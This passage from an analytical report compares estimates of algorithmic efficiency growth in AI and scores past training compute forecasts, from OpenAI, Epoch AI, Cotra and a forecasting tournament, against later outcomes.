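The 44-fold gain depends on when AlexNet's original training run ended. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target matters more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that the estimated pace can vary by a factor of about ten between easy and hard targets. Old designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes new methods look only slightly better. To reach a hard target, old designs might need almost unlimited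 compute.

### A scaling law with a time term

To avoid relying on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to many image classifiers at once, with the year as one of its inputs. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, with effective amounts that grow over time:

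N_eff = N × e^(n × t) and D_eff = D × e^(d × t)

loss = E + A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If two models have the same size and dataset, the later one has a lower predicted loss. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so better methods alone multiply effective compute by e^(n + d) each year.

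Each growth rate is the effect of one more year on the loss divided by the effect of more parameters or data. In the preferred fit, the rate is 0.004 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.06 for parameters and 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.90 for data. The two rates add up to 0.96, which corresponds to growth of e^0.96, or about 2.6 times a year. This is very close to the published median of 2.7 times a year, which is a doubling every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

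Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older collection. The fit can't show that efficiency grew steadily, because the formula assumes it did. They also tested whether the growth rate changed once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the date of the change. They saw a pronounced difference only for 2017, but they describe the test as statistically under-powered. They also warn that their method is unreliable for short periods.

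The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Across the ten versions that did best in cross-validation, the median doubling time was 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That interval corresponds to annual growth factors of 1.6 to 256.

### Joining many benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text is only a small part of what developers now want from a model, and most newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. It assumes that

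score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The next step relates a model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

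The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and Denain's team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. They then measured Δb, the yearly rise in b among the most capable models. Efficiency grows by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k) a year, which is about 6 with k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297.

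The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times a year. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4 times a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20 times. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the published doubling times into yearly growth factors.

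| Study | Measure of performance | Growth factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7 | Not estimated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |

The higher figure from 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also include gains from post-training. Reasoning models score higher partly because they generate more text before they answer, which takes more compute to run. The formula leaves out this extra compute and counts the higher score as a gain in training efficiency.

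Estimates also depend on whether a study measures catching up with an old result or advancing the best one. A developer that is catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the new model's total. In the 2025 study, efficiency grew by a factor of 6 a year among the most capable models and 9 among those with the best methods for their compute, which include smaller models. A direct search for later models that reached the same capability with less compute gave a median factor of 10 a year, with results from 2 to 400.

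Such comparisons can give badly wrong estimates over short periods. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 and came out about a month later, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million times a year, but the difference arose because the two companies chose to use different amounts of compute.

Even among older language models, the rate depends on the target. According to the 2024 study, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, while for GPT-2 it halved every 5.9 months. Efficiency therefore grew by factors of 1.7 and 4.1 a year.

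### Effective compute

Annual growth in effective compute is the product of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about 5 times for training compute and roughly 2 to 6 times for efficiency. The table combines these rates.

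| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 100,000-fold |
| 3 times | 15 times | 760,000-fold |
| 6 times | 30 times | 24 million-fold |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of about 240. The two ends of Epoch AI's interval for training compute growth, 4 to 6 times a year, lead to totals that differ by a factor of less than 8 over the same period. Most of the uncertainty about the past trend in a forecast of effective compute therefore comes from efficiency.

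### When compute and efficiency rise together

Much of that uncertainty arises because newer models have usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes the combined effect much easier to estimate from past data than the separate effects. On the capability scale, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year. If their training compute grew fivefold a year, compute contributed k × ln 5 of that gain and better methods contributed the rest. The following calculation uses three values of k from the 2025 study, the highest of which comes from fitting all models together instead of fitting Llama generations separately.

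| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Growth in efficiency per year | Yearly gain if compute grew only 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times | 0.47 |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 5 times | 0.43 |
| 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.4 times | 0.40 |

All three rows fit the same past trend, so a forecaster can extend the capability trend without knowing which row is right as long as both inputs keep growing at their old rates. The choice of row starts to affect the forecast when compute growth slows, which is also when past data are least able to show which row is right.

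Developers' choices can bias the estimates further. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) notes that companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If companies with better methods also use more data, a fitted scaling law attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates efficiency progress. If better methods let companies use less data, it overestimates progress. In his simulations, true efficiency growth of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact sizes seriously.

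The 2024 estimate may be too high for this reason. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data, β, at about 0.37, while the fit to historical models gave 0.04. The calculation of d divides by β, so using the higher value would cut the growth rate by a factor of about nine. Data efficiency would then grow by a factor of only about 1.1 a year instead of 2.5. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study suggests that most of its models were in a range of compute where it is hard to tell the competing scaling laws apart.

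Experiments that vary the methods while controlling compute avoid this bias, but they are expensive at the scale of frontier models.

### A few innovations and their dependence on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on small models to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the language-model trend implies when extended from 2014 to 2023. No gain in the 2024 study's data reached even 10,000-fold.

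One study removed innovations from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the one from the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design that Transformers replaced. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold, so multiplying separately published improvements can exaggerate progress.

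The gap between Transformers and LSTMs grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, the difference was about 77-fold. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, they attribute the gains as follows:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times |
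| Rebalancing parameters and data under the Chinchilla law | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale. Both help much less at small compute scales, and at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain could be only 20-fold.

The large numbers are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, whose scaling has been studied much less. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the first two changes still made up most of the explained gain. Their analysis left a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or many small innovations.

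If this account is right, efficiency can appear to improve without any new discovery. Transformers trained with growing compute pull further ahead of LSTMs each year even if their design stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts Transformers gain 63% a year over LSTMs but have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers. The paper assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage over LSTMs rises with roughly the cube root of compute. If compute only doubled each year, that advantage would grow about 27% a year.

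A forecast that multiplies growth in compute by a separate growth in efficiency would miss that link. It would also apply a rate estimated from small models to very large ones. About 80% of the models with known compute in the 2024 study used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 used 50,000 times the top of that range.

### Extending a trend made of jumps

Large innovations are rare. The 2024 study estimates that the Transformer was worth 7.2 times as much compute, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth a factor of 10, though they cost more to run. The two innovations were roughly seven years apart.

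Suppose small improvements double efficiency every year and a major innovation adds an eightfold gain every five years. A line fitted to a long history gives growth of 3 times a year and predicts a 27-fold gain over the next three years. The actual gain will be 8-fold if no major innovation arrives and 64-fold if one does. The average rate is correct, but the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three either way. Giving recent data more weight wouldn't help, for the same reason it failed on the stepped compute record.

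Forecasters have sometimes given the trend a ceiling as well. A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI took its growth in efficiency from computer vision, at 0.4 OOM or 2.5 times a year, and adjusted it for other kinds of AI using an internal poll. It limited the total gain with the formula

gain = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited gain ÷ limit))

The limit also came from the poll, and its median is about 160,000 times. Efficiency growing 0.4 OOM a year would take 13 years to reach that. Even when the gain without a limit would be a tenth of the limit, the formula lowers it by only 5%. A forecast for the next five years is therefore practically the same with or without the limit.

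A slowdown in compute growth could affect efficiency much sooner. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and the two growth rates are proportional on a log scale. If efficiency grows 3× a year while experiment compute grows 5×, slowing experiment compute growth to 3.6× would slow efficiency growth to about 2.4×. If training compute slowed equally, growth in effective compute would fall from 15× to 8.6× a year, compared with 10.8× if efficiency kept its old pace. The model assumes that researchers, human or AI, are not the bottleneck, so it rules out AI systems speeding up research without additional compute.

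### Checks against later outcomes

The preferred formula in the 2024 study accounted for about 91% of the variation in held-out results. But that figure came from cross-validation, which Epoch AI's tests for breaks also used, so it does not show whether a rate fitted to data up to 2020 would have predicted the models of 2023.

A review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), concluded that AI forecasting as a whole lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation of its influential models.

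The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) extrapolated threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency to a total gain of about 27-fold by the end of 2026, which implies a start in late 2023. Researchers could test this forecast by training a model with late-2026 methods and checking whether it matches a late-2023 model with 1/27 of the compute. They would have to choose the benchmark and model size in advance, because both can change the result. At the 2026 edition's range of 2- to 6-fold growth a year, the total gain over the same three years would be 8- to 216-fold.

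Comparing the two language-model studies gives a rougher check. The 2024 study's data end in 2023, and the 2025 study's main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. Over two years, the older rate of 2.7 times a year gives a 7-fold gain, while the newer central estimate gives 36-fold. However, the newer range of 1 to 50 times a year allows anything from no gain to 2,500-fold over the same period. The older forecast falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any forecast would.

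Ho and colleagues backtested a forecast of capability, which combines compute and efficiency. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. When they included the later data, they found that capability growth had nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year.

They also tested how soon their method could detect such a change. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all models sped up, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. Capability scores could show a break sooner than the yearly compute record, which can take years to confirm one. But an analyst would still need compute estimates for the new models, and a reliable value of k, to tell whether the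 change came from compute or from efficiency.

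## Past compute forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts of training compute are easier to check than forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, because they can be compared with compute figures for later models. The table below compares three extrapolated trends with what happened: the growth rate OpenAI published in 2018, Epoch AI's 2022 projection, and the growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI recommended in 2024. It also includes two forecasts of related quantities, one from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when AI might transform the economy and one from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest.

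Figures are in log₁₀ FLOP unless the table gives another unit, and a positive error means the prediction was too high. Epoch AI published the 25.90 prediction. The other FLOP predictions are calculated from published growth rates, and all the errors are also calculated.

| Made | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI's trend, extended from AlphaGo Zero | 28.93 in March 2023 | 25.32 (GPT-4) | +3.61 |
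| 2022 | Epoch AI's blend of a fast and a slow trend | 25.90 in 2025 | 25.70 (record in January 2025) | +0.20 |
| | | | 26.70 (record in July 2025) | −0.80 |
| May 2024, in hindsight | 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 | 25.17 to 25.44 in March 2023 | 25.32 (GPT-4) | −0.15 to +0.12 |
| | | 25.61 to 25.95 in December 2023 | 25.70 (Gemini Ultra) | −0.09 to +0.25 |
| May 2024, from data before June 2020 | 3.2 to 6.9 times a year from GPT-3 | 24.90 to 25.83 in March 2023 | 25.32 (GPT-4) | −0.42 to +0.51 |
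| | | 25.27 to 26.45 in December 2023 | 25.70 (Gemini Ultra) | −0.43 to +0.75 |
| May 2024 | 4 to 5 times a year from Gemini Ultra | 26.66 to 26.81 in July 2025 | 26.70 (Grok 4) | −0.04 to +0.11 |
| 2020 | Cotra's model | Effective compute grows 3.6 times a year | About 10.7 times a year | −0.47 per year |
| October 2022 | Tournament medians | Largest run by end of 2024 costs $35 million or $60 million | About $40 million | −0.06 or +0.18 |

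### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI reported in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. By its estimates, AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero, so extending the trend gives

1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(65 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 4,000 times GPT-4's compute. A forecast of no growth after AlphaGo Zero would have been closer, at 2.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) too low, and the older trend of doubling every two years closer still, at 1.3 OOM too low.

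OpenAI did not publish this extrapolation as a forecast. It wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last. But it thought the trend could continue for several more years if companies had enough economic incentive, and that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end in the short term.

The forecast error doesn't depend much on the exact doubling time or the starting model. AI Impacts, a research group that quoted the article soon after publication, recorded a doubling time of 3.5 months in the article's text and 3.43 months for the fitted line. A doubling time of 3.5 months would give a forecast of 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP for March 2023. Starting from AlexNet in December 2012 instead of AlphaGo Zero gives about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero's unusually large compute doesn't explain the error either.

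OpenAI's explanation of the growth gave a reason to expect it to slow. Most of the increase came from researchers paying to use more chips in parallel. Most results in its data used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and large results used 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016. Developers could scale up this quickly because they started with so few chips. Epoch AI later dated a slowdown at the frontier to around 2018, about when OpenAI published the trend. Carey's cost argument from the same summer would not have predicted this slowdown, since it was consistent with the growth continuing for up to ten years.

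### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

Epoch AI assumed that the fast growth of the deep learning era would end and that growth would return to the slower rate associated with Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and denser chips. It projected compute with

C(t) = C(2022) × e^(g* × t)

where t is the number of years since 2022. The growth rate g* is a weighted geometric mean of two rates:

g* = g_DL^w × g_M^(1 − w)

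The fast rate, g_DL, comes from a log-linear fit to models since 2010 and corresponds to a doubling about every six months. The slow rate, g_M, is the geometric mean of the rate fitted to older models and the rate for a 20-month doubling time. Epoch AI combined the two because it had so little data from before 2010. The weight on the fast rate falls over time:

w = exp(−t² ÷ (2 × R²))

R is the number of years from 2022 to the "reversion date", when growth should be closer to the slow trend than to the fast one. Epoch AI estimated R from how long developers could afford the fast trend. It gave a 75% probability to a scenario in which they could afford it for about 8 years, 20% to one of 12 years and 5% to one of 18 years. In the 8-year scenario, the price of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and specialised chips help very little.

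The printed formula for the weight w doesn't match Epoch AI's description. Epoch AI says that w equals one half at the reversion date, but when t equals R, the formula gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The weight reaches one half about 18% later, so with a reversion date 8 years away, it does so after 9.4 years. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the formula gives growth of 2.4 times a year at the reversion date, while a weight of one half would give 2.1.

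Read literally, the formula for C(t) also applies the growth rate at date t to the whole period since 2022, including the earlier years when growth was faster. Epoch AI's published medians rise too quickly between 2025 and 2030 to fit that reading, so its simulation probably added up the growth year by year.

For 2025, the median projection was 10^25.90 FLOP (7.9 × 10²⁵), with an interval of 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Gemini Ultra still held the record in January 2025, and its compute was well inside the interval. Grok 3 exceeded the interval in February, and by July Grok 4 was 0.80 orders of magnitude above the median. If the projection is for the start of the year, six months of growth explain part of that gap. Interpolating between the 2025 and 2030 projections gives a July 2025 median of 10^26.19 FLOP and an upper limit of about 10^26.49, so Grok 4 was still above the interval but only 0.51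 orders of magnitude above the median.

By September 2026 the interpolated median had risen to 26.83, which was 0.13 OOM too high because Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Because the record rises in steps, the smooth projection had been slightly too high, much too low and slightly too high again within two years.

Those steps also explain why the interval was too narrow. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths, each with growth rates refitted to a random sample of the data and a randomly drawn reversion date. The simulation covered uncertainty about the trend, but not the scatter of record-setting models around it. The interval for 2025 is 0.81 OOM wide, while the yearly gains in the record have a standard deviation of 0.50 OOM. The interval also extends further down than up, because an earlier reversion date lowers compute, but even the latest date can't raise growth above the fast trend.

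The method's distinctive feature, an expected slowdown, has hardly been tested. With a reversion date in 2030, blending in the slow trend lowers the projection by 0.05 orders of magnitude by the start of 2025 and by 0.7 by the start of 2030. The published median for 2030 is 10^28.67, or 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Record training compute would reach that level if it grew 2.7 times a year from Grok 4's level. The lower end of the 2030 interval, 10^26.71 FLOP, is almost exactly Grok 4's compute.

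Epoch AI called these results "projections, not predictions" and warned that they were probably not especially good forecasts, since Moore's law might break down. The results follow from a trend and an assumed end date, and the end date made almost no difference for the first three years.

### The 2024 retrodiction and the forecast after it

In a May 2024 article, Epoch AI checked its recommended growth rate by "retrodicting" GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It started from GPT-3's compute and release date and projected the training compute of the largest model at the time each was released. Growth of 4 times a year gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra, while 5 times a year gave 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the actual models were 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, which Epoch AI took as a sign that 4 to 5 times a year describes recent growth accurately.

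That is a fair description but a much weaker test of forecasting, because Epoch AI had fitted the growth rates to data that included both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The exact growth rate was 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2 times a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, so the recommended range was bound to do well.

Epoch AI also reported what a forecaster could have estimated before GPT-3. Training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models released between 2010 and June 2020, and by 6.9 a year for frontier models. Extrapolating the slower rate would have underestimated the compute for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by factors of 2.6 and 2.7, while the faster rate would have overestimated it by factors of 3.2 and 5.6. Epoch AI calls this range reasonably consistent with the outcomes, but the high prediction for Gemini Ultra is 15 times the low one, so a forecaster in 2020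 could have made only a rough prediction three and a half years ahead.

Choosing GPT-3 as the starting point also relied on hindsight, since GPT-3 was a large jump in compute. Extrapolating growth of 5 times a year from January 2020, when T5-11B was the largest language model, gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2023, which is 0.57 orders of magnitude below GPT-4. That error is larger than the error from starting at GPT-3 and using the wrong growth rate of 3.2 times a year.

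The published rate did better on the models that came afterwards. Carried forward from Gemini Ultra to July 2025, it gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI had published the rate more than a year before Grok 4, so its fit couldn't have used that model. This is the best result in the table, though it depends on when the forecast is scored:

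| Scoring date | Predicted record | Known record | Error (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | 26.34 to 26.45 | 25.70 (Gemini Ultra) | +0.64 to +0.75 |
| February 2025 | 26.42 to 26.54 | 26.54 (Grok 3) | −0.12 to 0.00 |
| July 2025 | 26.66 to 26.81 | 26.70 (Grok 4) | −0.04 to +0.11 |
| September 2026 | 27.35 to 27.62 | 26.70 (Grok 4) | +0.65 to +0.92 |

The forecast looks excellent when checked on the day a company released a record-setting model, and poor when checked just before. Checking on release dates favours the forecast because it started from one record-setting model and is then compared with another. A regulator planning its workload around the largest model at the end of 2024, for example, would have had a training compute estimate four to six times too high.

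The last row is provisional. If GPT-6 Astra used 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the rough estimates given earlier, the error for September 2026 would be between −0.06 and +0.21 OOM. If Astra used less compute than Grok 4, the error would not change.

### Cotra's model and the forecasting tournament

Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020, estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and other biological quantities as guides. It compares this with an estimate of how much effective compute developers could afford each year, which depends on spending, the price of computation and algorithmic progress.

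Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's model forecast effective compute growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, while the actual figure was about 10.7. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, even though she made the forecast before the current boom in data centre construction. About three-quarters of the error, on a log scale, came from algorithmic progress, which she expected to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and which was later estimated at 3.0.

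Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, which Astral Codex Ten considers too easy a target. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. She warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of her other inputs.

The "actual" growth of 10.7 times a year is an estimate from a 2025 review by John Crox, who multiplied Epoch AI's separate trends in spending, price, training time and efficiency. The first three multiply to 3.6 times a year, below the 4 to 5 times that Epoch AI gets by measuring training compute directly. Cotra's model also gave 3.6 times a year, but that included efficiency growth of 1.3 times, so its growth in training compute alone was about 2.8 times a year. That is about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year below Crox's 3.6 and 0.26 below Epoch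 AI's headline rate of 5.

The 2022 tournament tested judgement more directly, using 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. They exchanged arguments for four months and stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October. One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 would cost. Rose Hadshar, who compared the answers with Epoch AI's assumptions, gives medians of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts.

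Later estimates support those figures. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million, and Epoch AI used $60 million for the largest run of 2023. But GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed, so spending reached the level superforecasters had expected by the end of 2024 about 21 months before that date. The forecasts would score much worse if the cost included the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware.

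The longer-term forecasts look much too low so far. From the answers for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar inferred spending growth of 6% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 6% to 20% for experts. Combined with computation per dollar growing by a factor of 1.35 a year, that implies training compute growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year. At those rates, training compute would have about doubled between Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, but it rose tenfold. This isn't a proper test, because the inferred rates are averages over 26 years, and a forecaster could have expected fast growth followed by a long plateau.

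Forecasters who expected low spending gave sensible reasons. Training costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for years. OpenAI's 2018 trend implied that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Technology companies were cutting budgets. DeepMind's Chinchilla result suggested that developers lacked the text to train much larger models, and one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 then used almost eight times the compute of any earlier model. The forecasters were right that the old trend had broken, but they gave too much weight to a flat period of only a few years, as Holt's method did in the earlier trial when it was set to update quickly.

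Forecasters on the other side expected companies with large budgets to compete, and some followed Cotra in predicting that compute would grow rapidly until spending reached the limits of those budgets. Forecasts on this side were closer to what happened.

The tournament's question on algorithmic efficiency was about matching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, the same measure Cotra had used. The inferred growth rates were 1.2 to 1.6 times a year for superforecasters and 1.4 to 1.7 for experts. The tournament's forecasts and Cotra's therefore shared one source of evidence, and both were well below later estimates for language models.

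Judgement also did poorly against simple rules on the tournament's other questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scores 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects including AI, energy and weapons. Individual forecasters beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median did slightly better than predicting no change, but no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

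Some of this reflects the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well. On AI, the forecasters mostly underestimated progress. Across four benchmark questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

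### What a few overlapping tests can show

The table has ten rows, but its FLOP forecasts are scored against only three large jumps in the record: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the xAI models of 2025. A method that is right about GPT-4 will usually be nearly right about Gemini Ultra, because both forecasts start from GPT-3 and 79% of the time between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra had passed when GPT-4 came out. If yearly shocks accumulate as in the random walk, the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of √0.79, or 0.89. Two results with that correlation contain only as much information as 1.06 independent ones.

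A small error is also weak evidence, and the 2024 rate was probably accurate partly by luck. Even if a forecaster knew the true growth rate exactly, shocks with a standard deviation of 0.50 OOM a year would produce a typical error of 0.63 OOM between Gemini Ultra and Grok 4. The error would be 0.11 OOM or less about one time in seven, or about one time in four with the lower standard deviation of 0.29 used earlier.

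These tests also can't determine whether growth of 4 or 5 times a year is the better forecast. The two rates differ by 0.10 OOM a year. By the formula used earlier for detecting a break, using yearly gains to tell them apart would take 36 years with the smaller standard deviation and more than a century with the larger one. After five years, though, their forecasts differ by a factor of three.

A single outcome can still rule out a forecast if the error is large enough. OpenAI's trend missed GPT-4's training compute by 3.6 orders of magnitude (OOM). Over 65 months, yearly shocks of 0.50 OOM would accumulate to a standard deviation of about 1.2 OOM, so the miss was about three standard deviations. Growth of nearly 12 times a year did not continue, whichever starting model or scoring date is used.

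Hindsight also affects which forecasts get scored. Nobody kept a register of compute forecasts in 2018 or 2020, so a later list contains the ones people remember, often because they were influential or badly wrong. A forecaster in 2024 could look back and choose a growth rate, a starting model and a sample that had worked. A fairer test would fix these choices and the scoring dates before the outcome is known, then compare the forecast with one that assumes no growth and one that extends a straight line.

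### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts from 2025 come closer to that standard. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted how many models would exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of each year up to 2028.

Their method starts from the total compute available for AI work, including running models for users. To estimate its growth, they averaged two rates, giving the second three times the weight of the first. Total training compute in Epoch AI's list had grown 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023, and a forecast by Romeo Dean gave 3.4 times a year. The weighted average is 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that, and that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of the training share. The rest went to smaller models in roughly the proportions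 of 2017 to 2023. The table gives the medians of 1,000 simulations, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 0 (0 to 0) | 3 (0 to 8) |

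Early results roughly match Kumar and Manning's forecasts. In April 2025, they counted two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 brought the total to at least three, the low end of the range they forecast for the end of the year. As they predicted, no known model had passed 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker than it seems because they had set the model's main parameters using data from the same years. The counts also overlap, since those above fixed thresholds are cumulative and each year's figure includes the previous year's models. Four of the 24 predictions were of zero models above thresholds that nobody had yet reached.

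Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) ran a backtest, fitting the trend only to earlier data. Across four compute thresholds, forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 when based on data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when based on data up to 2019. The increase is modest, given that the older data end before GPT-3. But both tests predict only 2024, and they extrapolate training compute directly, whereas the published forecast calculates it from investment, chip prices and training time.

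Epoch AI's forecast relies partly on judgement. Epoch chose scenarios that roughly matched the average forecast of 13 staff members. In the median scenario, it also lowered the projected cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion, because a cluster at the original figure would require too much electricity. The median forecast is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 and 30 at the start of 2027, slightly higher than Kumar and Manning's 7 and 24. Both methods start from the same database, so their agreement is not independent support for either forecast.

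Dean's forecast seems to be the one behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI development published in April 2025. As Kumar and Manning describe the forecast, the number of AI chips grows 1.35x a year and their efficiency 1.65x, so total computing power grows about 2.25x. The share of that power used for AI work also grows 1.5x a year as leading developers build data centres, so overall growth is 3.4x a year.

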